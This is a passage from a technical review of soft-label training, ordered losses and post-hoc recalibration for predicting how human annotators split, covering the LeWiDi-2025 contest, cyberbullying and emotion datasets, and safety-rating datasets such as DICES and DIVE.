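| Residual network, from scratch | 58.1% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 93.1% |
| Residual network, pretrained | 60.1% | 62.2% | 92.1% | 94.3% |
| VGG, pretrained | 60.9% | 59.2% | 92.8% | 92.6% |

The squared loss gave the best results on three of the four networks. In ranking photographs by beauty, it raised the rank correlation from 0.50 to 0.54 for a network trained from scratch and from 0.67 to 0.68 for a pretrained one. Neither experiment tested whether a model could predict disagreement among raters, because each photograph had only one age group or beauty score.

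Hou and colleagues also tried an unsquared version, with distances that the network learned. Training drifted towards equal probabilities for every class. With one label per image, the unsquared loss is lowest for a confident prediction, so training had failed to reach the optimum. They got better results by adding a squared version of the distance term to cross-entropy, much as Frogner and colleagues had added KL.

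### Recent work on human ratings

Several papers from 2026 reject plain cross-entropy for rating scales because it ignores order. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) uses Hou and colleagues' loss for five-point ratings of advertisements in chatbot answers, though its evaluator outputs only the expected score. *RubriX* (2026), a model that grades text against a rubric, adds the ranked probability score to cross-entropy. The ranked probability score is much smaller, so training keeps adjusting its weight to make both terms contribute equally on average. Both terms are proper, so their sum, unlike Frogner and colleagues' mixture, is still lowest on average when the model predicts the population split.

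Plain cross-entropy also favours that split, so an ordered loss can help only when the model has to make errors, by favouring smaller ones.

*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) compares the ranked probability score and cross-entropy as training losses on human rating distributions, using language models that judge text. On ordered scales, training on the ranked probability score gave a lower JSD than cross-entropy in 39 of 42 comparisons, 30 of them statistically significant. When the models were tested on individual ratings with the ranked probability score, training on that score had a lead of only eight to three, with an average advantage of 0.002.

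The paper takes the JSD results as support for using the order of the labels, but JSD ignores order, so a lower JSD doesn't show that the remaining errors were smaller on the rating scale. Squaring the errors may matter more than order here. On three datasets with unordered labels, replacing cross-entropy with the Brier score also lowered JSD, from 0.200 to 0.196 on ChaosNLI, from 0.292 to 0.267 on DynaSent and from 0.345 to 0.341 on Scruples. Those comparisons used only one random seed.

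*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) trains models to predict whole rating distributions with three losses: Wasserstein distance, Wasserstein distance plus the squared error of the average rating, and a cross-entropy adapted to cumulative shares. The paper justifies the second loss by noting that Wasserstein distance doesn't directly constrain the average. Wasserstein distance does constrain it indirectly, because when ratings are equally spaced, the difference between two average ratings is the signed sum of the gaps between their cumulative shares. That difference can't exceed the Wasserstein distance, which sums the absolute sizes of the same gaps.

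Applying cross-entropy to cumulative shares is promising. It turns a six-point rating into five yes/no questions, such as "is the rating 3 or lower?", and scores each with a proper loss. The sum is therefore proper too, and it penalises a distant mistake on more questions than a near one.

### The LeWiDi-2025 contest

The 2025 contest on predicting how annotators split was the first to include rating scales. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* reports that 15 teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets.

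| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Annotators per item | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | how sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | Wasserstein |
| Paraphrase | whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | Wasserstein |
| Irony | whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | about 5 | Manhattan |
| Inference | entailment, neutral or contradiction | 500 | 4 | Manhattan |

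The organisers dropped cross-entropy because Rizzi and colleagues had reported that it has odd properties. For the two rating scales, they set the distance between neighbouring points to one. On the inference items, annotators could choose several labels, so the score averages three Manhattan distances, one for each label's yes/no split.

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, was built on a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 (Sorensen and Choi, 2025, *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*). DeMeVa (Ignatev and colleagues) prompted GPT-4o. The teams twinhter and McMaster trained small language models with information about each annotator. BoN Appetit averaged ten answers from Qwen3-32B without training it (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*). The last two rows of the table are the organisers' baselines.

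| System | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Irony | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 1.200 | 0.422 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 1.120 | 0.469 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.983 | 0.447 | 0.233 |
| McMaster | 0.803 | 1.605 | 0.439 | 0.638 |
| BoN Appetit | 0.928 | 1.797 | 0.466 | 0.356 |
| Most frequent split | 1.170 | 3.231 | 0.518 | 0.595 |
| Random guess | 1.543 | 3.350 | 0.687 | 0.676 |

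*Distance from the annotators' split; lower is better.*

A sarcasm score of 0.746 means that the predicted probability has to move three quarters of a point on average. The paraphrase scores look worse mostly because that scale is longer. Opt-ICL's paraphrase score of 1.200 is 12% of the largest possible distance on its scale, and its sarcasm score of 0.746 is 15% of the largest on that one.

Many of the differences are too small to separate the systems. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa tied for first on sarcasm, and the top three tied on the paraphrase data, which had only 50 test items. The small twinhter model did best on paraphrase and inference, where the same four people labelled every item and wrote explanations that systems could use.

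Opt-ICL had the best sarcasm score, a distance of 0.746, although it was trained with cross-entropy. Without training on the sarcasm data, its distance rose to 0.963. Ignatev and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained on Wasserstein distance, came close with 0.800. On the paraphrase data, training on Wasserstein distance gave a score of 1.590 and training on a version of JSD for cumulative shares gave 1.677, but scores varied by about 0.1 between runs. The systems differ in too many ways to tell from the contest which loss is best.

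### Whether small panels reward the median

When four to six people rate each item, a system could improve its Wasserstein score by predicting the median panel result instead of the population split. For example, suppose the population's sarcasm ratings split 40/25/15/10/6/4, and four people chosen at random rate the reply. Taking the median of each cumulative share across possible panels gives a very different prediction from that split.

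| Prediction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Expected Wasserstein | Expected Cramér |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True split | 40% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Medians | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The second prediction is implausible because it has nobody choosing 3 and a quarter of people choosing 4. It also leaves out the 10% who find the reply very sarcastic. But its expected Wasserstein distance is lower by 0.09, about the same as the gap between Opt-ICL and twinhter on sarcasm. Cramér distance ranks the true split first.

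Sorensen and Choi's choices suggest that something like this happened in the contest. Their model estimated a distribution for each annotator, and averaging these gave a natural prediction of the panel's split. A separate part of the contest asked for each annotator's single rating, for which they submitted the median of the annotator's distribution. When they tested several ways of predicting the panel's split on development data, an equal mixture of the averaged distributions and the single-rating predictions did best for sarcasm. The mixture also did best on the inference data, where the single predictions were the most likely labels.

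Mixing in single answers sharpens a prediction, which might simply have corrected a model that was too uncertain. The plain average did best on irony and paraphrase, so sharpening didn't help on every task. Only a test against much larger panels could show whether the sarcasm mixture moved toward or away from the population split.

Ignatev and colleagues raise the same concern about the paraphrase data, where four people rate each pair of questions on an 11-point scale. The pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" received ratings of −3, −1, 4 and 5, so the soft label assigns 25% to each of these and zero to every other rating. A smoother prediction would probably describe a larger group better, but Ignatev and colleagues found that models optimised for smoothness generally did badly under the contest's scoring.

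Ruiz and colleagues found that averaging ten answers from Qwen3-32B lowered the sarcasm distance on the training items from 1.00 to 0.91, while blending its answers with equal probabilities didn't help. Averaging softens a prediction only where the ten answers differ. They calculated that always picking the best of the ten would give 0.51, and treat this as the limit for any method of choosing among them. Part of that improvement is luck, because the best answer is chosen partly for happening to match the panel's sampling error.

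### Choosing the distances between labels

Setting every step to one is a value judgment. On a harm scale, it means mistaking severe harm for moderate is no worse than mistaking a safe answer for a mildly harmful one. Suppose a panel splits 50/20/20/10 between safe, mild, moderate and severe. Model D predicts 30/40/20/10, which exaggerates mild harm. Model E predicts 50/20/30/0, which misses severe harm.

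D's only cumulative gap is 0.2, at the boundary between safe and mild. E's is 0.1, between moderate and severe.

| Step from moderate to severe | Wasserstein, D | Wasserstein, E | Cramér, D | Cramér, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

When all steps count equally, E ranks first by both measures, even though it predicts that nobody will see severe harm. When the last step counts five times as much as the others, D ranks first by both. The ranking changes when the last step counts twice as much for Wasserstein distance and four times as much for Cramér distance, so the measures disagree between those two values.

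Cramér distance favours the population split for any positive step sizes. The step sizes affect which errors a model makes when it can't match every panel, and which of two imperfect models scores better. Cross-entropy doesn't require step sizes, but choosing it is also a judgment about which errors matter, because it treats every confusion between labels alike.

Other ways of setting distances can change the best prediction. Frogner and colleagues trained models to read handwritten digits using the numerical difference between digits, raised to a power. With powers near zero, the loss penalized all mistakes about equally and the model became certain of the right digit. As the power rose, the model spread its probability over neighbouring digits and eventually over all ten, because the distances were scaled to stay below one and high powers left almost no penalty for near misses. The spread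 came from the chosen distances, not from people finding the digits ambiguous.

Hou and colleagues had a network learn the distances between age groups from how similar the faces were in its own representation. The group aged 15–20 ended up closer to those aged 25–32 (0.24) than to those aged 8–13 (0.31). These distances are plausible for faces, but they don't show which mistake matters more. A shop checking whether customers are old enough to buy alcohol might care far more about confusing the 15–20 group with the 25–32 group. Similarly, a severe and a moderate answer may use similar words but have very different consequences.

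The numbers on a scale may also mean different things to different people. Ignatev and colleagues noticed that one of the four paraphrase annotators usually gave unrelated questions a 0, while the others gave them negative ratings. If one person writes 0 and another −5 for the same opinion, Wasserstein distance treats them as five steps apart. Better instructions would fix this more reliably than changing the step sizes.

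*AcuityBench* partly avoids forcing raters onto fixed points by letting them choose the boundary between two neighbouring levels of medical urgency, with half of the vote going to each level. The Wasserstein score still places the four levels one step apart, so confusing the two most urgent levels counts as much as confusing the two least urgent. If researchers also reported the average gap at each boundary, readers could apply their own step sizes.

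## Adjusting a model's probabilities after training

In several of the experiments so far, much of the gain from soft labels came from making an overconfident model less certain. Recalibration can do the same to a trained model without retraining it. Researchers take the model's predictions on some held-out items, fit a small function that brings those predictions closer to the labels, and apply that function to every later prediction. This takes far less compute than another training run, so the case for retraining on soft labels depends on what it adds beyond recalibration.

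In *Capturing Label Distribution*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) trained RoBERTa on single labels, then softened its predictions until their average entropy matched that of the ChaosNLI panels. This reduced KL divergence from 0.548 to 0.281 on the SNLI part and from 0.799 to 0.324 on the MNLI part. Training the model further on 1,000 pairs with ten labels each reduced it to 0.203 and 0.179. Softening, which required fitting only one number, achieved about 77% of the improvement from further training on both parts.

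### Temperatures, isotonic maps and matrix maps

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by one number, T, which softens predictions when it is above one and sharpens them when it is below. The usual way to choose T is to minimise cross-entropy on held-out items. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple condition, where z is a raw score, q the adjusted prediction and s the label shares:

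average of Σ q_i z_i = average of Σ s_i z_i.

The fitted temperature makes the average raw score under the predictions equal the average raw score under the labels.

An isotonic map is more flexible. It replaces the model's probability for a label with the value of a step function that never decreases. Suppose a model gives "entailment" probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four items, and the human shares are 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The human share falls from the first item to the second, so the fitting procedure averages those two shares, and the four outputs become 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. With three or more labels, each label gets its own step function, and the outputs then need rescaling to add up to one.

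A matrix map, also known as Dirichlet calibration, computes softmax(W log p + b), where p is the model's original prediction, W is a square table of weights and b holds one constant per label. With three labels, there are 12 numbers to fit, nine in W and three in b. Temperature scaling is the special case where W has 1/T along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is zero. The extra numbers let the map correct errors that temperature scaling can't, such as giving "severe" too much probability whenever "moderate" is likely. The map can also change which label is most probable, which temperature scaling never does.

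### Why majority labels give the wrong temperature

Each of these functions must be fitted to labels, and majority labels make the fitted temperature too low. For example, a model might give ten sentence pairs the same raw scores of 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. People split 62/25/13 on eight of the pairs and 25/62/13 on the other two. Under the majority labels, the average raw score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, which gives a temperature of about 1.07 and a prediction of 82/13/5. Under the soft labels, the average is only 1.96, which gives a temperature of about 2.5 and a prediction of 57/26/17, close to the average human split of 55/32/13.

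Tao and colleagues proved a version of this result and found the same pattern in real models. For one network on CIFAR-10H, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with soft labels. They also tested whether a more flexible function could make up for fitting to majority labels. The table shows true-label ECE, where a prediction is correct if it matches the label of a randomly drawn annotator.

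| Adjustment | CIFAR-10H, majority labels | CIFAR-10H, soft labels | ChaosNLI, majority labels | ChaosNLI, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 4.3% | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Matrix map | 4.5% | 1.3% | 11.6% | 2.6% |

*Results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H and RoBERTa-large on ChaosNLI. Without any adjustment, the errors were 5.0% and 27.8%.*

With majority labels, the matrix map did slightly worse than a single temperature. Setting a separate temperature for each item based on the model's scores didn't help either, with errors of 4.4% and 11.4%. The choice of labels mattered much more than the function.

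Tao and colleagues also offer a method that needs only majority labels. It smooths the labels by the model's average uncertainty about them, then fits a temperature to the smoothed labels. On ChaosNLI, this cut RoBERTa's error from 10.6% to 4.2%. The method relies on the model's average uncertainty being close to the annotators' average disagreement, which nobody can check without individual votes. For one network on skin images with simulated annotators, the method gave a temperature of 3.98, while fitting to soft labels gave 2.68, and the error fell only from 17.0% to 15.5%.

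### Nine comparisons on images and text

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much the wrong temperature worsens the soft Brier score. The experiment covered three sizes of image network on CIFAR-10H and three sizes of language model on each part of ChaosNLI. Dogah fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to the soft labels of half the test items, then scored both on the other half. The soft-label temperature scored better in all nine comparisons, by only 0.002 to 0.003 on images but by far more on text.

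| Model | Part of ChaosNLI | Accuracy | Soft Brier, majority-label temperature | Soft Brier, soft-label temperature | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | SNLI | 75% | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.045 |
| BERT-base | SNLI | 71% | 0.206 | 0.156 | 0.050 |
| BERT-large | SNLI | 53% | 0.318 | 0.265 | 0.053 |
| DistilBERT | MNLI | 50% | 0.302 | 0.169 | 0.134 |
| BERT-base | MNLI | 53% | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.119 |
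| BERT-large | MNLI | 52% | 0.232 | 0.158 | 0.074 |

*Dogah calculated the gaps before rounding.*

Isotonic maps gave the same picture, with gaps of 0.054 to 0.136 on text and 0.002 to 0.003 on images.

Dogah had predicted that larger models would have larger gaps. The SNLI results fit that prediction, but the MNLI results show the reverse. Dogah calls the MNLI result inconclusive because accuracy there was near chance. The models were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is poor for this task but above the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels, so they had learned something. The same objection applies to BERT-large's SNLI result, because its accuracy there was only 53%. Without that model, the only evidence for the SNLI trend is a difference of 0.005 between two models.

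The text gaps probably also overstate how much accuracy is lost by using majority labels. Dogah fitted the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set but the soft-label temperature on ChaosNLI itself, whose pairs Nie and colleagues had picked for being contested. A temperature fitted to ordinary pairs would be too low for contested ones even with perfect labels. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on the same ChaosNLI items, and their Brier gaps were 0.017 and 0.020. On images, where the choice of items matters less, their gaps of 0.002 and 0.004 agree with Dogah's.

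### Cyberbullying severity, step by step

Bisharat and colleagues give the most detailed account of what recalibration can and can't replace. They used 9,553 Instagram comments, each of which five raters had labelled "not cyberbullying", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". They kept only comments that at least three raters called cyberbullying and that had a single most common severity level. All five raters agreed on the severity of only 392 comments (4.1%).

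That figure understates how many targets are unanimous. The researchers dropped the "not cyberbullying" votes before calculating each split, so a comment with three votes for "mild" and two for "not cyberbullying" counts as 100% mild. This gives at least 662 more comments a unanimous target, bringing the total to at least 11%.

They trained two copies of the same DeBERTa model, one on majority labels and one on the raters' splits, and tested them on Instagram posts that neither copy had seen. They then adjusted the majority-label copy's probabilities, using more information each time. The last column shows how far each adjustment moved that copy's soft Brier score from its original value towards 0.069, the researchers' estimate of the sampling-noise floor.

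| Model | Total variation | Soft Brier | Cross-entropy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.318 | 0.294 | 1.244 | 0% |
| + temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.263 | 0.182 | 0.836 | 50% |
| + matrix map fitted to majority labels | 0.237 | 0.164 | 0.798 | 58% |
| + matrix map fitted to soft labels | 0.233 | 0.144 | 0.764 | 67% |
| Trained on soft labels, + the same kind of map | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.755 | 70% |

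*Each "+" row replaces the adjustment in the row above it.*

Fitting one parameter to majority labels achieved half of the possible improvement. The soft-label map brought the majority-label model to 0.144 without retraining. The model trained on soft labels scored 0.155 before recalibration and 0.137 after being given its own map, so the recalibrated majority-label model was closer to the raters than the soft-label model was before recalibration.

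The percentages are too low, because 0.069 underestimates the floor. Bisharat and colleagues divided 1 − Σs² by the panel size, five, but the unbiased estimate divides by four, which raises the floor to about 0.086. The dropped votes raise it further. With a floor of 0.086, the order of the steps stays the same, but the soft-label map closes 72% of the gap and retraining plus a map closes about 76%.

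Most of the soft-label map's benefit depended on its extra flexibility. A single temperature fitted to soft labels scored 0.161, hardly better than the majority-label map's 0.164. Replacing the map's 12 numbers with a small network of about a thousand parameters gave almost no further benefit, with a score of 0.143.

The remaining advantage of retraining is small but probably real. It appeared with all five random seeds, averaging 0.009. It was also 0.009 when the researchers hid one vote per comment from both training and recalibration and scored the models against that vote. But retraining didn't help with severe comments. On the 487 comments where "severe" was the most common rating, the recalibrated majority-label model did slightly better than the retrained one in six of ten test folds.

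"Severe" was the most common rating on 5.1% of comments. This model flags 4.4% of comments as severe and the retrained one flags 3.5%, so both flag too few, and the retrained one is further off. Bisharat and colleagues say that this model flags too many, on the grounds that it flags more than the retrained one.

### One vote per item is enough to fit the map

One vote per comment can be enough to fit a map to soft labels. When Bisharat and colleagues fitted the map this way, it scored 0.146, the same as in a matching run with all five votes. Cross-entropy has the same expected gradient with one random vote as with the full split, and the map uses the same 12 numbers for thousands of comments, so the noise in single votes averages out.

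Tao and colleagues also found that fitting a temperature to one random vote per image works about as well as fitting it to the full vote splits. On CIFAR-10H, true-label ECE was 1.53% with one vote and 1.51% with the full splits, and the two methods differed by at most 0.6 percentage points in all eight settings. They needed only about 250 images to bring the error below 2%. *Distributed NLI* (2021) makes the same argument for training a whole model.

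The single vote has to come from a randomly chosen rater. Bisharat and colleagues suggest that a platform could use "the single labels it already has", which is true if each label is one person's answer. If each label came from a vote or a discussion, fitting to it gives the majority-label map, which scored 0.164. Checking the result also takes more than one vote on at least some items, because one vote per item isn't enough to estimate the noise floor.

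### Irony, abuse and gender

Bisharat and colleagues repeated the experiment on EPIC, where people judged whether texts were ironic, and ConvAbuse, where they rated abuse towards chatbots on a five-level scale. The table shows the share of the gap closed on each dataset.

| Dataset | Temperature, majority labels | Matrix map, soft labels | Soft-label training and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying severity | 50% | 67% | 70% |
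| Irony | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| Abuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

The soft-label map added nothing to temperature scaling on irony and did worse on abuse. With five labels, a matrix map has 30 numbers to fit instead of 12, so it may have overfitted the abuse data. Temperature scaling was more dependable, producing 71%, 94% and 84% of the total improvement on the three datasets, similar to the 77% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. How much of the gap it closed depended on how overconfident the original model was.

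EPIC also records each rater's gender. Men and women called nearly the same proportion of texts ironic, 32% and 30%, but their majority verdicts differed on 26% of texts. Some of those differences must be due to chance, because each text had only a few raters of each gender. The researchers compared each model's predictions separately with the men's split and the women's split.

| Model | Soft Brier, men | Soft Brier, women |
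|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| + soft-label map | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on soft labels | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Both groups benefited, and almost all of the benefit came from the map. The difference between the groups stayed about the same, at 0.037 with the map and 0.038 after retraining. Bisharat and colleagues explain that a shared model makes one prediction per text and can't give men's and women's views different weight.

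That explains why neither group's views can be matched exactly, but not why women's fit is worse. If equal numbers of men and women rated a text, the average of their two splits would be equally far from both. Women's fit could be worse because more of the raters were men, or because the women's splits came from fewer people and were noisier. Bisharat and colleagues acknowledge that noise may account for part of the difference. Subtracting each group's noise floor would show how much. The experiment would also need repeating on a task where misjudging a group's views does more harm than it does when the task is recognizing irony.

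### Why recalibration rarely finds the contested items

There is still reason to train on soft labels, because a model of disagreement should get more than average distance right, and recalibration does much less for the rest. On ChaosNLI, Kohli's models trained on majority or smoothed labels had entropy correlations of no more than 0.494 even after temperature scaling, compared with 0.643 for soft-label training.

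With two labels, a temperature can't change which items look most contested, because an item's entropy depends only on the size of the gap between its two raw scores, and dividing every gap by the same number keeps the gaps in the same order. With more labels, a temperature or a matrix map can reorder some items. But no function of the model's probabilities can separate a unanimous comment from a divided one if the model gives both the same probabilities.

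On the cyberbullying data, a method can achieve a good average distance without estimating disagreement separately for each comment. Bisharat and colleagues replaced each of the majority-label model's predictions with the average split of all comments that had the same top label. This lookup has three possible outputs, one for each severity level, so it treats every comment the model labels mild as equally contested. Its average distance was 0.154, about the same as the 0.155 for the uncalibrated model trained on soft labels.

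Zhang and colleagues found that global adjustment had side effects on ChaosNLI. After recalibration, the model was no longer confident about any pair, although people were nearly unanimous on many of them. Shifting a fixed amount of probability from the top label to all labels also created splits that rarely occur among people. Annotators seldom divide between entailment and contradiction, so the smaller of those two shares averages 0.03 in their labels. This average was 0.02 in the original model's predictions, 0.06 after the shift, and 0.04 after training on pairs with several labels.

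Most of the average distance came from overconfidence that affects nearly every item in the same way, which a few fitted numbers can correct. Ranking items by how contested they are requires information about each one. Soft-label training can supply that information, as it did on ChaosNLI, but only if the items contain clues about who will disagree and the labels are precise enough to learn from. Neither recalibration nor soft-label training worked on the cyberbullying comments. Recalibrating the soft-label model raised the correlation between its confidence and the raters' disagreement only from 0.117 to 0.143, and the model still picked out contested comments at close to chance.

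A team that wants predictions with about the right spread should therefore recalibrate first, then check how much improvement is still possible. Identifying contested items will probably require soft-label training, and the team should test whether that training has worked before relying on it.

### Emotion labels from language models

Recalibration also works on language models not trained on the task. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four small or low-cost models to label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions. They sampled 40 answers per comment from each model and used the share of answers naming each of 28 emotions as that model's prediction. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the annotators' split, in bits.

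| Model | No adjustment | Temperature | Bias correction | Isotonic map for each emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Temperature scaling hardly helped, probably because an emotion that a model never names in 40 answers gets a share of zero, which scaling can barely change. Bias correction subtracts the average amount by which a model overuses each emotion. It suited Llama, whose average share for "disapproval" was 27 percentage points higher than the annotators'. Isotonic maps reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three of the models but increased it for Qwen, which had smaller biases to correct.

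Every recalibrated model remained far behind a RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions, which scored 0.299. The comparison may overstate RoBERTa's advantage, because the researchers drew their 2,000 comments from the whole dataset and RoBERTa may have been trained on many of them. Before recalibration, the rank correlation between model and annotator entropy was 0.20 to 0.24 for the four language models and 0.47 for RoBERTa. Inoshita and colleagues report that isotonic maps also improved this correlation. A separate map for each emotion can improve it by capturing which emotions people generally disagree about, even if the map adds no information about the particular comment.

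The gap was much smaller on cyberbullying severity, which has only three labels. Bisharat and colleagues applied their 12-number map to Qwen3.6-27B, which had received the raters' instructions but no labelled comments beyond the examples in them. Its soft Brier score fell from 0.342 to 0.149, close to the recalibrated DeBERTa model's 0.144. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.160, slightly worse than the lookup with three outputs. Much of the information the map supplies is how often this group of raters uses each level.

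Whether recalibration seems to help can also depend on the choice of measure. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained several classifiers on GoEmotions soft labels and then fitted temperatures to majority labels. Their own method averages predictions from 30 sampled versions of the classifier's final layer. The best of the simpler methods averages predictions from five separately trained versions.

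| Method | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after | JSD before | JSD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sampled versions | 2.02 | 0.193 | 0.079 | 0.490 | 0.528 |
| Five trained versions | 0.69 | 0.107 | 0.078 | 0.527 | 0.470 |

For Inoshita and Ueno's own method, the temperature improved ECE against majority labels but moved the predictions further from the annotators' splits. They attribute the method's high original ECE to predictions that were spread out like the annotators' answers. But a temperature of 2.02 makes predictions less certain, which suggests the original ones were too confident.

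JSD improved when the temperature sharpened predictions and got worse when it softened them. With three to five annotators and 28 emotions, most emotions get no votes on any one comment, and overly concentrated predictions score better on JSD against such small panels. The scores therefore don't show which method comes closer to the wider population's split, but they weaken the claim that the new method matches annotators best, because its JSD is better before recalibration but worse afterwards (0.528 against 0.470).

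## Testing calibration on contested safety ratings

None of the datasets so far has both a large panel and a question about harm. ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item, but its raters judged sentence pairs. The cyberbullying comments have only five raters each, too few to tell a badly calibrated model from a noisy panel. A few public datasets now have both, with dozens of people judging whether the same chatbot reply or generated image is harmful.

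### The DICES conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) released two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters | 123, all in the US | 173, in the US and India |
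| Ratings per conversation | 123 | 60 to 70 |
| Raters flagged as unreliable | 19 | 13 |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |
| Expert safety labels | all conversations | none |

In DICES-350, the questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations such as endorsing a brand. Raters answer yes, no or unsure to each. Any "yes" makes a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". If there is no "yes", any "unsure" makes it "unsure". Excluding the 19 flagged raters, just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

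This rule turns small slips into "unsafe" verdicts. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions at random, a harmless reply gets an "unsafe" verdict 15% of the time with 16 questions and 21% of the time with 24. Some of the verdicts in a small "unsafe" minority may therefore come from slips, and the soft labels of the two sets aren't directly comparable.

Aroyo and colleagues flagged raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Removing them from DICES-350 leaves 104 people: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half are in Generation Z. The researchers recruited this pool to compare groups, so its average rating doesn't represent the US population.

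In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) describe collecting the DICES-990 ratings in two rounds, four months apart. Nineteen people took part in both, and 11 of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times. Ten is not many when each conversation comes with 25 questions, but one person contradicted themselves 3,199 times. The 19 may include some of the raters flagged as unreliable. Real disagreement between raters was also common. On about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each got 15 to 25 of the 40 votes, so a panel of three or five raters could easily have reached either verdict.

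### Generated images and borderline prompts

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a similar dataset for images. It has 1,000 prompts, each paired with an image generated from it, covering sexual, violent and biased content. The 637 raters fall into 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs, so each pair has about 32 ratings. Raters used a five-point scale to say how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

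Trained raters had already judged every image against a written safety policy. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which these raters disagreed, so DIVE, like ChaosNLI, contains more contested items than a typical collection.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides a test with a finer scale, in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts are borderline by design. Raters judged only the prompts, so this dataset can test a model that screens requests but not one that judges replies.

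### Disagreement between groups

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example from DICES-350. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

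Average differences between groups are much smaller. Homan and colleagues analysed both DICES sets with a statistical model that allows for differences between individual raters and conversations. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to choose something other than "safe". Some groups were tiny, such as a group of ten Indigenous raters. The paper also reports a strong effect of age but contradicts itself on the direction. Older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the text, but fewer "unsafe" ratings according to a figure caption.

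In DIVE, the chance that a Black rater would give a higher harm score than a White rater was 57%, where 50% would mean no difference. It was 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for Generation Z compared with Generation X. All three figures moved closer to 50% when raters judged how harmful others would find the image. In PluriHarms, features of the prompt explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while rater traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included.

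Groups that differ little on average can still differ a lot on particular items. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five and looked for images that one group would usually flag and everyone else would usually pass. They found 24 to 28 such images each for South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, or about 5% to 6% of the 450 images that concerned bias. A model could match every group well on average and still fail on these images.

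### Different uses of the severity scale

A score of 3 from one group may not mean the same as a 3 from another. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied this on DIVE in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, using two measures. Both compare a group's scores with reference labels, such as those from the policy raters. The first is high when each step up the scale makes an unsafe label more likely. The second is high when the group gives higher scores to images labeled unsafe than to the rest.

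With the policy raters as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure but about as well as others on the second. They could tell unsafe images from safe ones, but their intermediate scores carried less information about the policy raters' verdicts. For example, as East Asian raters' scores went from 1 to 3 on the 0-to-4 scale, the chance that the policy raters judged the image "unsafe" did not rise consistently.

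Black groups came last on both measures when Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the rest of the crowd, but not when they compared it with the policy raters. A group can therefore score low because it sees harm differently from the reference raters, even if its members use the scale carefully. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

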